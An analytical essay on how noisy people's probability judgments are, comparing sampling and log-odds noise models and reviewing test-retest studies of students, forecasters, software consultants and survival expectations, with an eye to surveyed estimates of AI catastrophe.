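The variance followed the inverse U, and the fitted line had a negative intercept in all four experiments. Misreading alone would give an intercept of zero, and typing errors and misunderstood questions would raise it by adding variance. The negative intercepts are therefore good evidence that people adjust their answers after sampling. They don't rule out misreading as well, because misreading moves a person along the line without shifting it.

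The small values of N are less certain. Zhu and colleagues had earlier fitted the same model to the first two datasets with a different method and found medians of 10 and 48. To compare the methods, Sundh and colleagues simulated people with a known N and tried to recover it. The older method's estimates were off by 20 on average and the new one's by 7. This is a good reason to prefer the new method, but an average error of 7 is still large relative to an estimate of 3. Much of that error probably arose because some of the simulated people had an N as high as 250. The negative intercept is clearer in the groups than in individuals. It was statistically significant for only 4 of the 84 people in the second experiment and 27 of the 69 in the third, about as many as Sundh and colleagues expected from their simulations, given so few answers per person.

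A student who remembers typing 30 a quarter of an hour earlier and repeats it will look like someone with a large N. If many students did this, the true samples are even smaller than they appear from the table.

### The rival account, noise in log-odds

In the invented panel, by contrast, each answer is a settled judgment in log-odds plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. This model can produce much the same pattern of variances as the Bayesian sampler.

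A small shift of e in log-odds moves a probability p by about p(1−p)e, so log-odds noise with variance σ² gives the stated probabilities a variance of roughly σ²[p(1−p)]². Like the sampling variance, this is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Plotted against p(1−p), it curves upwards, so a straight line fitted to it tends to have a negative intercept. A researcher who fits a line to answers with log-odds noise could therefore find the negative intercept that is supposed to identify the Bayesian sampler.

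Sundh and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that σ would have to exceed about 0.8 to reproduce the intercepts they observed, and they set the log-odds models aside because the match depends on the value of σ, while the sampler predicts a negative intercept whatever its parameters are. That does favour the sampler, but a σ of 0.8 isn't implausible. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, analysed data from 11 people who each made 10,000 estimates of the chance of drawing a green ring from a box whose contents changed without warning. Compared with an ideal forecaster who saw the same draws, their estimates had a σ of between about 0.8 and 0.95, depending on the model. Some of this deviation came from slow updating, since people changed their estimate after only about 9% of the draws, so the random part may have been smaller.

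In the same data, not everyone's answers drift towards 50%. The median estimate in tasks of this kind follows the true probability closely. Costello and Watts explain this by two effects of noise that cancel within each person. Noise pulls her estimate towards the middle, but it also distorts her judgment of whether recent draws fit that estimate, which pushes the estimate back towards the extremes. Khaw and colleagues found that individuals were biased, some towards 50% and others towards the extremes, and that these biases cancelled only when the researchers pooled the data. Neither (1−2d)P + d nor the Bayesian sampler's formula can describe someone whose estimates are biased towards the extremes. The individual biases persisted over ten sessions, so they are part of people's considered judgments, not their occasion noise.

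The rival accounts differ most for small probabilities. At p = 1%, sampling three instances gives answers with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for log-odds noise with a σ of 0.7.

### What happens near zero

Suppose an event makes up 5% of the instances in someone's mind, and she samples three of those instances. The table shows what she will say under each sampling model, with b = 0.29 for the Bayesian sampler and the matching misreading rate, d = 0.081, for Costello and Watts's model.

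| Instances she counts | Bayesian sampler: answer | How often | Misreading: answer | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 86% | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 36% | 14% | 33% | 28% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.7% | 67% | 4% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.2% |
| **Average answer** | **12%** | | **12%** | |
| **Standard deviation** | **11 points** | | **19 points** | |

In both models her average answer is 12%, more than twice the 5% in her mind. Her answers vary much more in the misreading model, so we can use the variance data to distinguish the two.

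Her answers are also skewed, because an error can raise them a lot but lower them only slightly. Under the Bayesian sampler, she says 8% six times out of seven. A researcher who asks her twice has about a 75% chance of getting the same answer both times, which would make her opinion seem firm. When the answers differ, they nearly always differ by a factor of at least 1.8, and usually by more than four.

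By coincidence, the sampler's answers have almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation as those of the middle member of the invented panel. In log-odds, the mean corresponds to 10% and the standard deviation is 0.68. The panel member's answers usually fall between 5% and 18%, while the sampler's stay at 8% and then jump to 36%. The standard error of measurement can't distinguish these patterns, but the difference matters to anyone planning around the answers.

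Lopsided noise affects groups as well. If 100 people all have the same underlying probability of 5% and each answers once, the mean of their answers will be about 12% and the median 8%. Reporting the mean would give the group a higher figure than 86 of its members gave, entirely because a few happened to think of a bad case. Even without the adjustment (b = 0), most people would say 0%, and the occasional answer of 33% would raise the mean to 5%.

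The example also exposes a weakness in the sampling account. With N = 3 and b = 0.29, a person can never answer below 8%. If the event made up 1% of her memories instead of 5%, her lowest answer would still be 8%, and she would give it on 97% of occasions. With the values from the fourth experiment, the lowest possible answer is 4%. She would need to sample about 28 instances to say 1%, and about 290 to say 0.1%. Sundh and colleagues admit that both models rule out parts of the scale that people sometimes use. People either add further error when they report a number or reach very small probabilities in some other way.

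Part of the trouble may be the assumption that the adjustment pulls everyone towards 50%. In *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged the probabilities of dice rolls. Their answers were pulled towards values below 50% and also varied most there. Changing the number of alternatives shown, or using mostly high or mostly low probabilities, made no difference. The Bayesian sampler can reproduce this variability if its prior has more imaginary instances against the event than for it, but the biasing mechanism in Costello and Watts's model can't. In the example above, a prior of the same total weight that pulled towards 20% would lower the smallest possible answer from 8% to 3% and the average from 12% to 7%. That helps explain an answer of 3%, but the model still can't produce 0.1%.

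### Noise that looks like overconfidence

Noise can also make a forecaster look biased when her considered judgments are perfect, and the apparent bias can go either way.

Suppose she judges 500 events, of which 100 each have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of happening. Her considered judgments are exactly right, but half the time she slips to the next level up or down, with equal chance. If a slip would take her below 10% or above 90%, she stays put. These figures are invented.

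To see how a forecaster treats very likely events, a researcher collects 100 events that each had a 90% chance of happening. The forecaster said 90% for 75 of them and 70% for the other 25. Her average is 85%, which is below 90%, so she looks underconfident.

A second researcher checks how often events happen when she says 90%. He too has a hundred of her forecasts, 75 for events with a 90% chance and 25 for events with a 70% chance. About 85 of the events happen, so she now looks overconfident.

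Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how they are sorted. Studies of opinion revision had sorted answers by the objective probability and mostly found underconfidence. Calibration studies, which check how often people are right when they claim a given confidence, had sorted answers by the probability people stated and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments.

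The same thing happens with low probabilities. When the forecaster in the example says 10%, the event happens 15% of the time. For events that really have a 10% chance, her average answer is 15%. So a reader with one low estimate from her should adjust it upwards, while a reader with her average over many events known to be equally unlikely should adjust it downwards. The correction depends on what the reader already knows about how common such events are, and there is no agreed figure for AI catastrophe.

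Noise may not explain all observed overconfidence. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique in the same journal, examined this question. Noise of a given size can produce only a limited amount of apparent overconfidence, and anything beyond that is a real bias. But researchers can know the size of the noise only if they have asked people the same question more than once.

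### From students' guesses to experts' estimates

None of these experiments tested experts who had a week to think. Sundh and colleagues expect the inverse U to hold in other populations, but they say more research is needed to confirm it.

Their fourth experiment asked about events that could happen only once, such as a second term for Joe Biden in the 2024 election, so nobody could recall past instances of them. The students' answers about these events still followed the inverse U, with an N and a b within the range found for weather events. Uniqueness alone, then, doesn't seem to change how people produce a number. But the students typed answers to 120 questions in little more than half an hour, for course credit, so the experiment provides little evidence about careful thought.

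An expert may be less noisy because she considers more cases, which means a larger N in the model. She may also have written down her reasoning or published a figure that she now repeats, though repeating a figure doesn't make it better informed.

There is also reason to expect deliberate estimates to be just as noisy. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 29 people to problems that required inference instead of recall. Participants learned, for example, how an economy's interest rates related to its trade deficit and retirement savings, then estimated the probability of one of these from the others. To stop people from repeating remembered answers, each problem had 20 versions that were logically the same but differed in subject matter or in which variable they asked about. Although each problem had a correct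 answer, two answers by the same person to the same underlying problem differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average.

The same person's answers varied least when they had one clue to reason from and more when they had two, whether the two clues agreed or conflicted. This is modest evidence that having more to consider can make answers less stable. Answers also varied most in the first of the five subject areas, after which the variation settled to a steady level. If that holds elsewhere, people are least consistent when they answer an unfamiliar question for the first time, as most people who take a survey about AI catastrophe are probably doing.

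Experts often break a hard question into steps, such as whether anyone will build a sufficiently capable system, whether it will be dangerous, and whether people will fail to contain it, and then multiply the probabilities. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but each step has its own noise, and multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. If each of three steps varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.4 in its logarithm, the product's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √3, or about 0.7. For a small probability, the logarithm and the log-odds are almost the same, so the result is close to the log-odds noise of the invented panel, and the expert can arrive at 0.1%. For estimates that small, log-odds noise seems a better working description than a sample of three remembered or imagined cases, though the evidence for this is indirect.

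The sampling account could still describe how she estimates each step. She has no past AI catastrophes to recall, so she would have to imagine how the coming decades might go. If only a few futures come to mind on a given day, her estimate will depend heavily on which ones.

The possibilities a person considers in succession may also resemble each other. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the mind moves from one possibility to a nearby one, with an occasional large leap, instead of drawing each independently. They base this partly on experiments in which people tried to tap out a three-second interval a thousand times. Errors resembled earlier errors over long stretches, and most changes were small while a few were very large. If probability judgments behave the same way, a retest within the hour will share some of the first answer's error even if people have forgotten what they wrote. However,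 tapping a key is very different from forecasting a catastrophe, so these experiments are weak evidence that they do.

### Whether there is a judgment to measure

The sampling and log-odds accounts both assume that a person's changing answers come from something stable, either a stock of memories or a settled number. On a question as remote as AI catastrophe, many people may have neither. Political scientists have argued about a similar problem since 1964, when Philip Converse examined how the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed sides. But answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated. Converse concluded that a minority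 held firm opinions and that the rest had none and answered more or less at random, giving what became known as non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that measurement error would produce the same pattern. If everyone has a stable opinion and a vague question adds random error to each answer, the correlation between two sets of answers also won't depend on the years between them. When Achen corrected for this error, with a method similar to Spearman's formula, he found that the underlying opinions were highly stable. Well-informed people gave answers nearly as erratic as everyone else's, so he attributed the inconsistency more to the questions than to the respondents.

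The correlations can't show whether Converse's theory or Achen's is right. Suppose that answers to a yes-or-no question correlate at 0.4 over any interval. As in Converse's theory, 40% of people could always repeat themselves, half of them saying yes and half no, while the other 60% answer as if flipping a coin. Or, as in Achen's, everybody could have a stable leaning and answer with a reliability of 0.4. A researcher would need many answers from each person to tell these apart. Those answers should reveal two separate kinds of people if Converse is right, whereas if Achen is right, most people should lean one way or the other without being entirely consistent.

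For probabilities, the natural way to express a non-attitude is to say 50%, as in "who knows". Kolvoort and colleagues found a spike of answers at 50%, which was tallest when the clues conflicted. 50% was the correct answer to one kind of problem with conflicting clues, but the spike also appeared in another kind, where the correct answer was 80%. Only some people's answers fell into two clusters. So the same person may work out an answer on one occasion and say 50% without working it out on another, which fits neither Converse's division of people into two camps nor a single bell curve around a settled view.

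Non-attitudes alone can't explain the students' answers about weather and politics. When a student's three answers to a question averaged near 0% or 100%, they were close together. If the students had been making up numbers at random, their answers would have varied about equally for every question.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third view in 1992, that people answer from whichever of their often conflicting considerations happen to come to mind. This closely resembles the sampling account, with considerations in place of remembered days. It allows for real instability without implying that the answers are meaningless, because someone with mostly worrying considerations will usually give worried answers.

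If Zaller and Feldman are right, a person's average answer depends on what brings the considerations to mind. Someone asked about AI catastrophe after an hour's conversation about cyberattacks draws on different thoughts than she would after a conversation about new medicines. If a researcher asks her many times in each setting, her answers may settle at different averages, say 15% in one and 5% in the other, with no fact about which is her real view. The researcher can still measure either average, provided they keep the setting the same on every occasion and report what it was.

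More answers would help much less if the person had a true non-attitude. Her average would also settle eventually, perhaps near 50% because that is her answer when she has no idea. The researcher would then know precisely how she responds to questions she can't answer, but would have learned nothing about AI.

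## Measured reliability of probability judgments

Researchers have rarely asked people for the same probabilities twice and published how well the answers agreed. One exception is a 1993 study in which Whitcomb and colleagues gave 42 students general-knowledge questions in three sessions at least a week apart. The students stated their probabilities in three response modes (ways of expressing the same judgment). The mean correlations between answers were 0.741, 0.694 and 0.737, or about 0.72 overall. The mean absolute differences were 0.080, 0.085 and 0.067, so a student's two answers to a question differed by about 7 to 9 percentage points on average.

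General-knowledge questions suit a retest because their answers don't change and students rarely hear news about them, although a student may look one up between sessions. If the correlations are averages over students, they measure reliability across questions, not how well a single question would separate confident students from doubtful ones.

The students used only the upper half of the probability scale, from 0.5 to 1, as is usual when a person picks one of two possible answers and says how sure she is. A small difference between answers is weaker evidence of reliability on this scale than on the full one. Two numbers drawn at random differ by 0.333 on average on the full scale, but by only 0.167 on the half-range scale. A mean difference of 0.08 is therefore about half of what random answers would produce on the scale the students used.

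A half-range scale can also hide a large change. Someone who is 60% sure of one answer in the first session and 60% sure of the other in the second has changed their probability for each answer by 20 points, but a researcher who compares only the two confidence figures will record no change.

### From an average difference to a standard deviation

A mean absolute difference compares two noisy answers. To estimate how far a single answer is from the considered judgment, we need some assumptions. Suppose that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent between sessions, and that considered judgments don't change.

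1. The difference between two answers is then normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2.
2. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80.
3. The mean absolute difference is therefore σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

Turning this round gives

σ ≈ 0.89 × mean absolute difference

A mean absolute difference of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07. A student whose considered judgment is 75% would answer below 68% or above 82% about a third of the time.

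We can check this figure against the correlations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.071 and the reliability is 0.72, the standard deviation of all the answers must be 0.071/√0.28, or 0.13. Answers spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The published correlations and differences are therefore reasonably consistent, provided the students used most of the scale.

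The normality assumption matters more. If students repeated their answers exactly on three questions out of four and changed the fourth by 0.32, the mean absolute difference would still be 0.08. But the standard deviation of the noise would be 0.11 instead of 0.07, because large changes affect a standard deviation more than a mean difference. Real answers cluster on round numbers, and people repeat them, so 0.07 is probably a little low.

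Whitcomb and colleagues also found a small downward drift in the answers. With a σ of 0.07, even a two-point drift would raise the mean absolute difference by less than 0.2 points.

### Older studies, and shifts that affect a whole session

The figure of 0.72 has some support from older work that Whitcomb and colleagues review. Peterson's 1965 study also found a mean correlation of 0.72. Beach, in 1966, reported results for only the 15 most consistent of his 36 subjects, which makes his figures hard to use. For example, if 36 people's correlations averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.12 (an invented figure), the top 15 would average about 0.83, and part of their apparent consistency would be luck. The review also covers experiments by Goodman (1973) and Branthwaite (1974), but this literature is small for a measure that economists, doctors and intelligence analysts all rely on.

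A correlation doesn't show whether a person's answers all moved up together from one session to the next. Regressing the second answers on the first and checking for a slope of 1, as researchers have sometimes done, isn't a reliable test for such a shift, because random noise alone lowers the slope. If a student's answers average 75% with a reliability of 0.72, the questions she first put at 95% will get 89% on average the second time, and those she put at 55% will get 61%, even without any systematic change. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, recommend testing directly for changes in the mean or median and in the variance.

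In one set of probability judgments, shifts in the centre were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in variability, and they favoured neither direction. The variance tended to fall over the early sessions, so people's answers may need a session or two to settle.

A shift in the centre means that a person is more confident about everything on Tuesday than she was the Tuesday before. For a single question, this is part of the occasion noise. It matters more when a researcher asks several related questions in one sitting and hopes that the errors will cancel. Suppose the noise of 7 points consists of a session-wide shift of 3 points and question-by-question noise of 6.3 points. If all the noise were independent across questions, averaging 20 answers would reduce it to 1.6 points. Because all 20 answers share the shift, the average still has noise of 3.3 points.

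The answer format also contributes some of the noise. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* found more random error on the 0 to 100 scale than on seven-point rating scales. But answers in the two formats were highly correlated, and plots of individual people's answers looked much the same in both. So people seem to express nearly the same judgment in either format, and some of the noise arises when they turn that judgment into a percentage. Seven-point ratings may be steadier, but they can't replace percentages in calculations that require a probability, such as setting an insurance premium.

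### Professionals

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake. Ashton (2000) reviewed retest studies of professionals who made judgments similar to those they made at work. The studies came from four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business. Some repeated a few cases within one session, while others repeated the whole task days or months later. Average reliability differed among the four areas and between the two designs. Ashton found the studies so uneven in design and quality that he called knowledge of this basic property of judgment "quite meager".

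Meteorologists give probabilities more often than any other professionals, and the evidence on their reliability is mixed. Hammond and Lusk (1991), in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, summarise several studies of expert forecasters. In one, every forecaster received the same few pieces of information and judged the chance of hail. A simple weighted sum of that information closely reproduced their forecasts. This is indirect evidence of low noise, because a fixed formula can't predict random error. The formula's correlation with a person's forecasts can't exceed √R, where R is the reliability of those forecasts, so a correlation of 0.9 would require a reliability of at least 0.81 (or somewhat less, if the formula had been fitted to so few forecasts that it matched some of the noise by chance).

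Other studies in the same project concerned microbursts, sudden downdraughts that endanger aircraft near the ground. Forecasters agreed only modestly when given exact values for the warning signs, and even less when they had to read the signs themselves as they watched a storm develop. These results measure disagreement between people rather than occasion noise, but in their overall conclusions Hammond and Lusk report that expert judges agreed only moderately with themselves as well as with each other. The hail forecasts may have been orderly partly because someone had already decided what the forecasters should look at.

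The most detailed retest of professionals outside these fields concerns estimates of work hours, not probabilities. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how long they would take to make changes to a real database system. Each consultant attended three half-day sessions about a month apart and estimated 20 tasks at each. Six tasks appeared twice, in different sessions. The consultants had access to the system's documentation, and most spent at least as long on an estimate as they would at work.

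The two estimates correlated at 0.7, close to the correlation for students' probabilities. Yet the higher estimate exceeded the lower by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%. One consultant raised the estimate for one task from 8 hours to 25 and cut the estimate for another from 80 hours to 30. The two estimates were identical in only 7 of the 42 pairs, and in 15 pairs one was at least double the other.

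Grimstad and Jørgensen print all 84 estimates, so readers can recalculate the correlation on a logarithmic scale, where going from 8 hours to 16 counts the same as going from 40 to 80. The correlation then rises to about 0.83. The standard deviation of a single estimate around the person's considered judgment is 0.42 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even with a correlation this high, the estimates for more than a third of the tasks doubled or halved.

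The study included only seven consultants, and the correlation mixes differences between tasks with differences between consultants. The study also provides little evidence about which consultants are noisier. More accurate estimators seemed slightly less consistent (a correlation of −0.3 between past error and inconsistency), but leaving out one consultant changed the correlation to +0.4. The overall size of the noise is better supported, since every consultant changed at least one estimate by a factor of two or more.

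Adding up the six tasks cancelled only some of the noise. The median inconsistency fell from 50% for single tasks to 36% for the total. If the tasks had been equally large and their errors independent, it would have fallen to around 20%. A few big tasks dominated some consultants' totals, which probably explains much of the difference. An expert who builds an estimate of AI catastrophe out of several steps faces a similar problem if most of her uncertainty comes from one step.

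### How long people expect to live

The Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that follows older people, has asked respondents since 1992 how likely they are to live to a given age. Its interviews are two years apart, so a changed answer may be a reasonable response to a change in health, such as a heart attack, rather than noise.

De Bresser (2016), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations*, avoided this problem by using two unrelated surveys that had asked members of a representative Dutch panel nearly the same survival questions. Most respondents answered both in June, and the median gap was one week. One survey asked them to type a percentage from 0 to 100. The other showed them a coarser scale from 0 to 10, which the Health and Retirement Study has also used. According to de Bresser, nobody had previously tested the test-retest reliability of survey respondents'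 expectations.

The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the respondent's sex and the age asked about. About a fifth of the answers were identical. *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2019) compares these results to those for questions about life satisfaction, which have similar reliability.

The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the noise, if the reported rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones. Among men asked about reaching 75, the answers had standard deviations of 23 points in one survey and 19 in the other, with a correlation of 0.66. This implies that the differences between the two answers had a standard deviation of nearly 18 points, and that the noise in a single answer had one of 12.5. The same calculation gives up to 17 points for the other groups. These estimates are about twice the students' 7 points, but the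 Dutch respondents' scale was also twice as wide, so the two groups were about equally noisy relative to the width of their scales.

Some of this noise comes from rounding. A person who believes 73% might type 70 or 75 in one survey and choose 7 in the other. If each respondent rounded no more than the scales required, between 24% and 37% of the pairs could reflect one underlying belief, depending on the target age. If they rounded as heavily as their answers allow, the share rises to between 61% and 77%.

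The larger figures overstate how consistent the answers are. Under the generous rule, 100% and 55% count as consistent, because someone who answers 100% may be rounding to a multiple of 100 and could believe anything from 50% to 100%. Yet 65% and 55% count as a conflict, because anyone who gives either number must be rounding fairly finely. A simpler test in the 2016 version allows the same error on every answer. Reconciling 70% to 80% of the pairs requires an error of 10 points each way, and even 20 points leaves more than 15% of the answers about living to 85 or 90 unreconciled.

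Real changes of mind seem to explain little of the inconsistency. The share of consistent answers stayed the same when de Bresser looked only at people who reported the same health both times, and again when he kept only surveys less than four weeks apart. He concludes that the differences probably reflect measurement error. But the surveys differed in their earlier questions as well as their scales. One asked a single question about health before the survival questions, while the other asked 14, on matters such as weight, smoking and visits to the doctor, which may have brought different considerations to mind. Average answers for the two younger target ages hardly differed between the surveys, but for living to 85 or 90, the survey with the 0 to 10 scale gave averages about 10 points higher.

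In each survey, 15% of the answers were exactly 50%, which might reflect a non-attitude, but most of these answers look genuine. People chose 50% most often for ages around which many people do die, and only 3% to 4% of respondents gave it for every age they were asked about, as someone with no idea presumably would.

Each person answered several survival questions, so de Bresser also fitted a curve to all their answers at once to estimate a lasting individual tendency towards optimism or pessimism. These tendencies correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 between the surveys, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 for single answers. The surveys measured fairly reliably who expects a long life, but less reliably how likely a particular person thinks she is to reach 80. Year-to-year changes in one person's answers were even less reliable.

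### Attitudes and risk tolerance for comparison

Recent retests of other survey answers help to put these correlations in context. None of them asked for probabilities.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a language model can predict a person's survey answers. As a benchmark for the model, 1,052 American adults answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated 79.5% of their answers. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the questions offer only a few options, and guessing the most popular answer to each would have matched people 59.3% of the time.

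*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used older public data to examine how people describe their own willingness to take financial risks. In a US panel, 3,712 people chose one of four levels in 2007 and again in 2009. In Berlin, 109 people rated themselves from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart.

| Question | Gap | Correlation | How answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
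| Chance of living to 75, 80, 85 or 90 (de Bresser) | Median 1 week | 0.53 to 0.68 | About 80% differed |
| Attitudes, questions with ordered answers (Park and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 0.76 | 20.5% differed, over all 150 questions |
| Financial risk, four levels (Bakshi and colleagues) | 2 years | 0.47 | 41% differed |
| Financial risk, 0 to 10 (Bakshi and colleagues) | 6 months | 0.54 | 34% moved by 2 or more |

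The shares in the last column depend heavily on how many answers people could choose from, so the correlations are the better comparison. They show that probability judgments are not unusually reliable or unreliable. The risk questions have the lowest correlations, but also the longest gaps between test and retest, and one of those gaps spans the 2008 financial crisis. The average answer barely changed over those two years, which rules out a large common shift but not real changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Bakshi and colleagues accept that neither retest fully separates error from changes of mind.

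The participants in Park and colleagues' study also took a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, and its retest correlation was much higher, at 0.95. Personality may be steadier than opinion, but the test also bases its five scores on 44 questions, so much of the noise in single answers cancels out. This can't happen in a survey that asks for only one probability.

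### Remembering the first answer

All of these coefficients may be too high, because a person who remembers her first answer can repeat it. Suppose that a share m of people's second answers are exact copies from memory, that the rest are fresh, and that memory is no better for some kinds of answer than for others. Since copied answers share the first answer's error, the covariance between sessions is the variance of considered judgments plus m times the variance of the noise, and dividing by the total variance gives

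test-retest correlation = R + m(1 − R)

To recover the reliability from an observed correlation r, we can rearrange this as R = (r − m)/(1 − m). For a correlation of 0.72:

| Answers copied from memory | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The differences also understate the noise if some students remembered their first answers and repeated them. If 30% of the second answers were copies, the other 70% would account for the whole mean difference of 0.08, and the noise in a fresh answer would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points instead of 7.

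Nobody knows the value of m for Whitcomb's students, but where a researcher reports the share of identical answers, that share is an upper limit on m, because it includes every answer copied from memory as well as round numbers that people gave twice without remembering them. Among the Dutch respondents asked about living to 75, 22% of the pairs matched. Even if every match came from memory, the men's correlation of 0.66 would still imply a reliability of 0.56. For the software consultants, 17% of whose estimates were identical, the figure of 0.83 on the logarithmic scale would fall to about 0.80.

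The limit doesn't cover vaguer memories. A student may remember only that she was "fairly sure" of an answer and settle on 80% where she had said 85%. The two errors are then no longer independent, but counting identical answers won't reveal this. Recalling the reasons for an answer may have a similar effect. Someone who worked out her life expectancy from her grandparents' ages will probably think of them again next week, and sooner than she would have without the first survey.

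Researchers can make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers. Grimstad and Jørgensen mixed their six repeated tasks in with 48 others, left at least a month between repeats, and assumed that the consultants would not notice. The Dutch respondents saw a different scale each time, but they could easily convert a remembered 70% into a 7. Kolvoort and colleagues went furthest, by disguising each repeated problem as a new one. By the conversion above, their average difference of 11 to 14 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points for a single answer on the full scale, which is close to the lower end of the Dutch figures. But disguising a problem can change how people think about it, so some of those 10 to 12 points may be due to the disguise.

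### From the middle of the scale to its ends

Most of the direct evidence on the reliability of probability judgments comes from students answering questions about settled facts, and nearly all of it concerns the middle of the scale. The Dutch men's average estimate of their chance of living to 90, 26% on the percentage scale, is about the lowest group average. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often far lower, so we can't use these data to determine how noisy an estimate of 2% is.

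Several accounts of noise fit judgments in the middle of the probability scale equally well. If the students' standard deviation of 7 points applies at 75%, three simple assumptions give very different amounts of noise for someone whose considered judgment is 2%.

| Assumption | Standard deviation at 75% | Standard deviation at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise in percentage points everywhere | 7 points | 7 points |
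| Answers are proportions in a random sample of 37 instances | 7 points | 2.3 points |
| Same noise in log-odds everywhere (σ = 0.38) | 7 points | 0.7 points |

The top row can't be right, since more than a third of the answers would have to be negative. The choice between the other two rows matters. Under the log-odds assumption, about two thirds of the person's answers fall between 1.4% and 2.9%. Under the sampling assumption, she often says 0% and sometimes 5% or more. An inexpensive retest of a few hundred people on events with chances of around 1% would settle which assumption is right, but such studies are surprisingly hard to find.

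The software estimates tell us a little about small probabilities, because hours of work can also vary by large factors and can't fall below zero. Their noise of 0.42 in logarithms is close to the students' 0.38 in log-odds, and the two scales are nearly the same for small probabilities. If noise of about this size held for rare events, someone with a considered judgment of 2% would usually answer between 1.3% and 3%. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because one figure comes from seven consultants and the other depends on choosing 75% as the probability at which to convert to log-odds. The invented panel's noise of 0.7 is considerably higher than either.

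Survival questions seem the closest match to a question about AI catastrophe, except that respondents have much more evidence to draw on. Both concern a future event that happens once and may be decades away, and researchers can compare many people's answers to the same question. But people estimating their own survival know how old their relatives were when they died and whether they themselves are ill, and they have watched other people grow old. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such experience, so her answers may well be noisier than the 12 to 17 points of the Dutch panel, at least if her estimates fall in the middle of the scale.

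### Reliable answers and reliable accuracy scores

Studies of forecasting often report a different kind of reliability, which is how consistently the same people are accurate. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the Bayesian sampler) followed 1,147 people through seven surveys in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Five of the surveys asked for forecasts of quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. People either gave a probability for each of several ranges or named the value that the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of not exceeding.

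People's accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys correlated at 0.26 for the probability format and 0.58 for the other format. Everyone answered the same two sets of six questions both times, but with the formats swapped, so each correlation compares scores on different questions. Accuracy scores also depend on what happened as well as on what the person said. For both reasons, the 0.26 should not be read as the reliability of people's probabilities.

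Suppose Ana gives 70% to six events in spring and 70% to six others in autumn, with no occasion noise. If five of the spring events happen but only three of the autumn events do, her Brier score nearly doubles, from 0.16 to 0.29, even though her answers haven't changed.

Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasters to see why the probability format does so badly. When a quantity came out close to the expected value, good and bad forecasters received similar scores. When it came out far from the expected value, only poor forecasters who had put an extreme probability on the right range by luck had a chance of a perfect score, so the scores didn't help to identify skill in either case.

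At a correlation of 0.26, the forecasters who score best on six questions will mostly have been lucky. By the standard formula relating test length to reliability, it would take nearly 70 such questions to raise the reliability of the scores to 0.80. Forecasting tournaments ask at least that many. Researchers have also estimated noise from tournament records, but they compared forecasts with outcomes instead of asking forecasters the same question twice.

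With enough questions, accuracy scores can be highly reliable even when the answers behind them are noisy. If noise shifts each of a forecaster's probabilities by 10 points, up on some questions and down on others, it will worsen her score by about the same amount each year over several hundred questions. A good forecaster can therefore score well year after year, even though any one of her probabilities might have been 10 points higher on another day.

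## What noise costs in accuracy and what averaging recovers

A forecaster whose answers move by several points from one day to the next loses little accuracy. If this occasion noise averages to zero and is unrelated to what happens, it adds exactly its variance, σ², to her expected Brier score. Students answering general-knowledge questions show noise with a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points, which adds 0.07², or about 0.005. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

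To derive this, we write her answer as T + E, where T is her considered judgment and E is the noise, and we let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

1. The score for one answer is (T + E − Y)² = (T − Y)² + 2E(T − Y) + E².
2. Over many occasions E averages to zero whatever T and Y are, so the middle term disappears.
3. The average of E² is σ².

This leaves the score of her considered judgment plus σ². Here T has to be the average of her percentages rather than her log-odds, so that the errors average to zero on the probability scale.

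Suppose her considered judgment is 75%, but she says 68% half the time and 82% the other half. If the event happens, those answers score 0.1024 and 0.0324, an average of 0.0674. A steady 75% would score 0.0625, which is 0.0049 lower. The difference is the same if the event doesn't happen.

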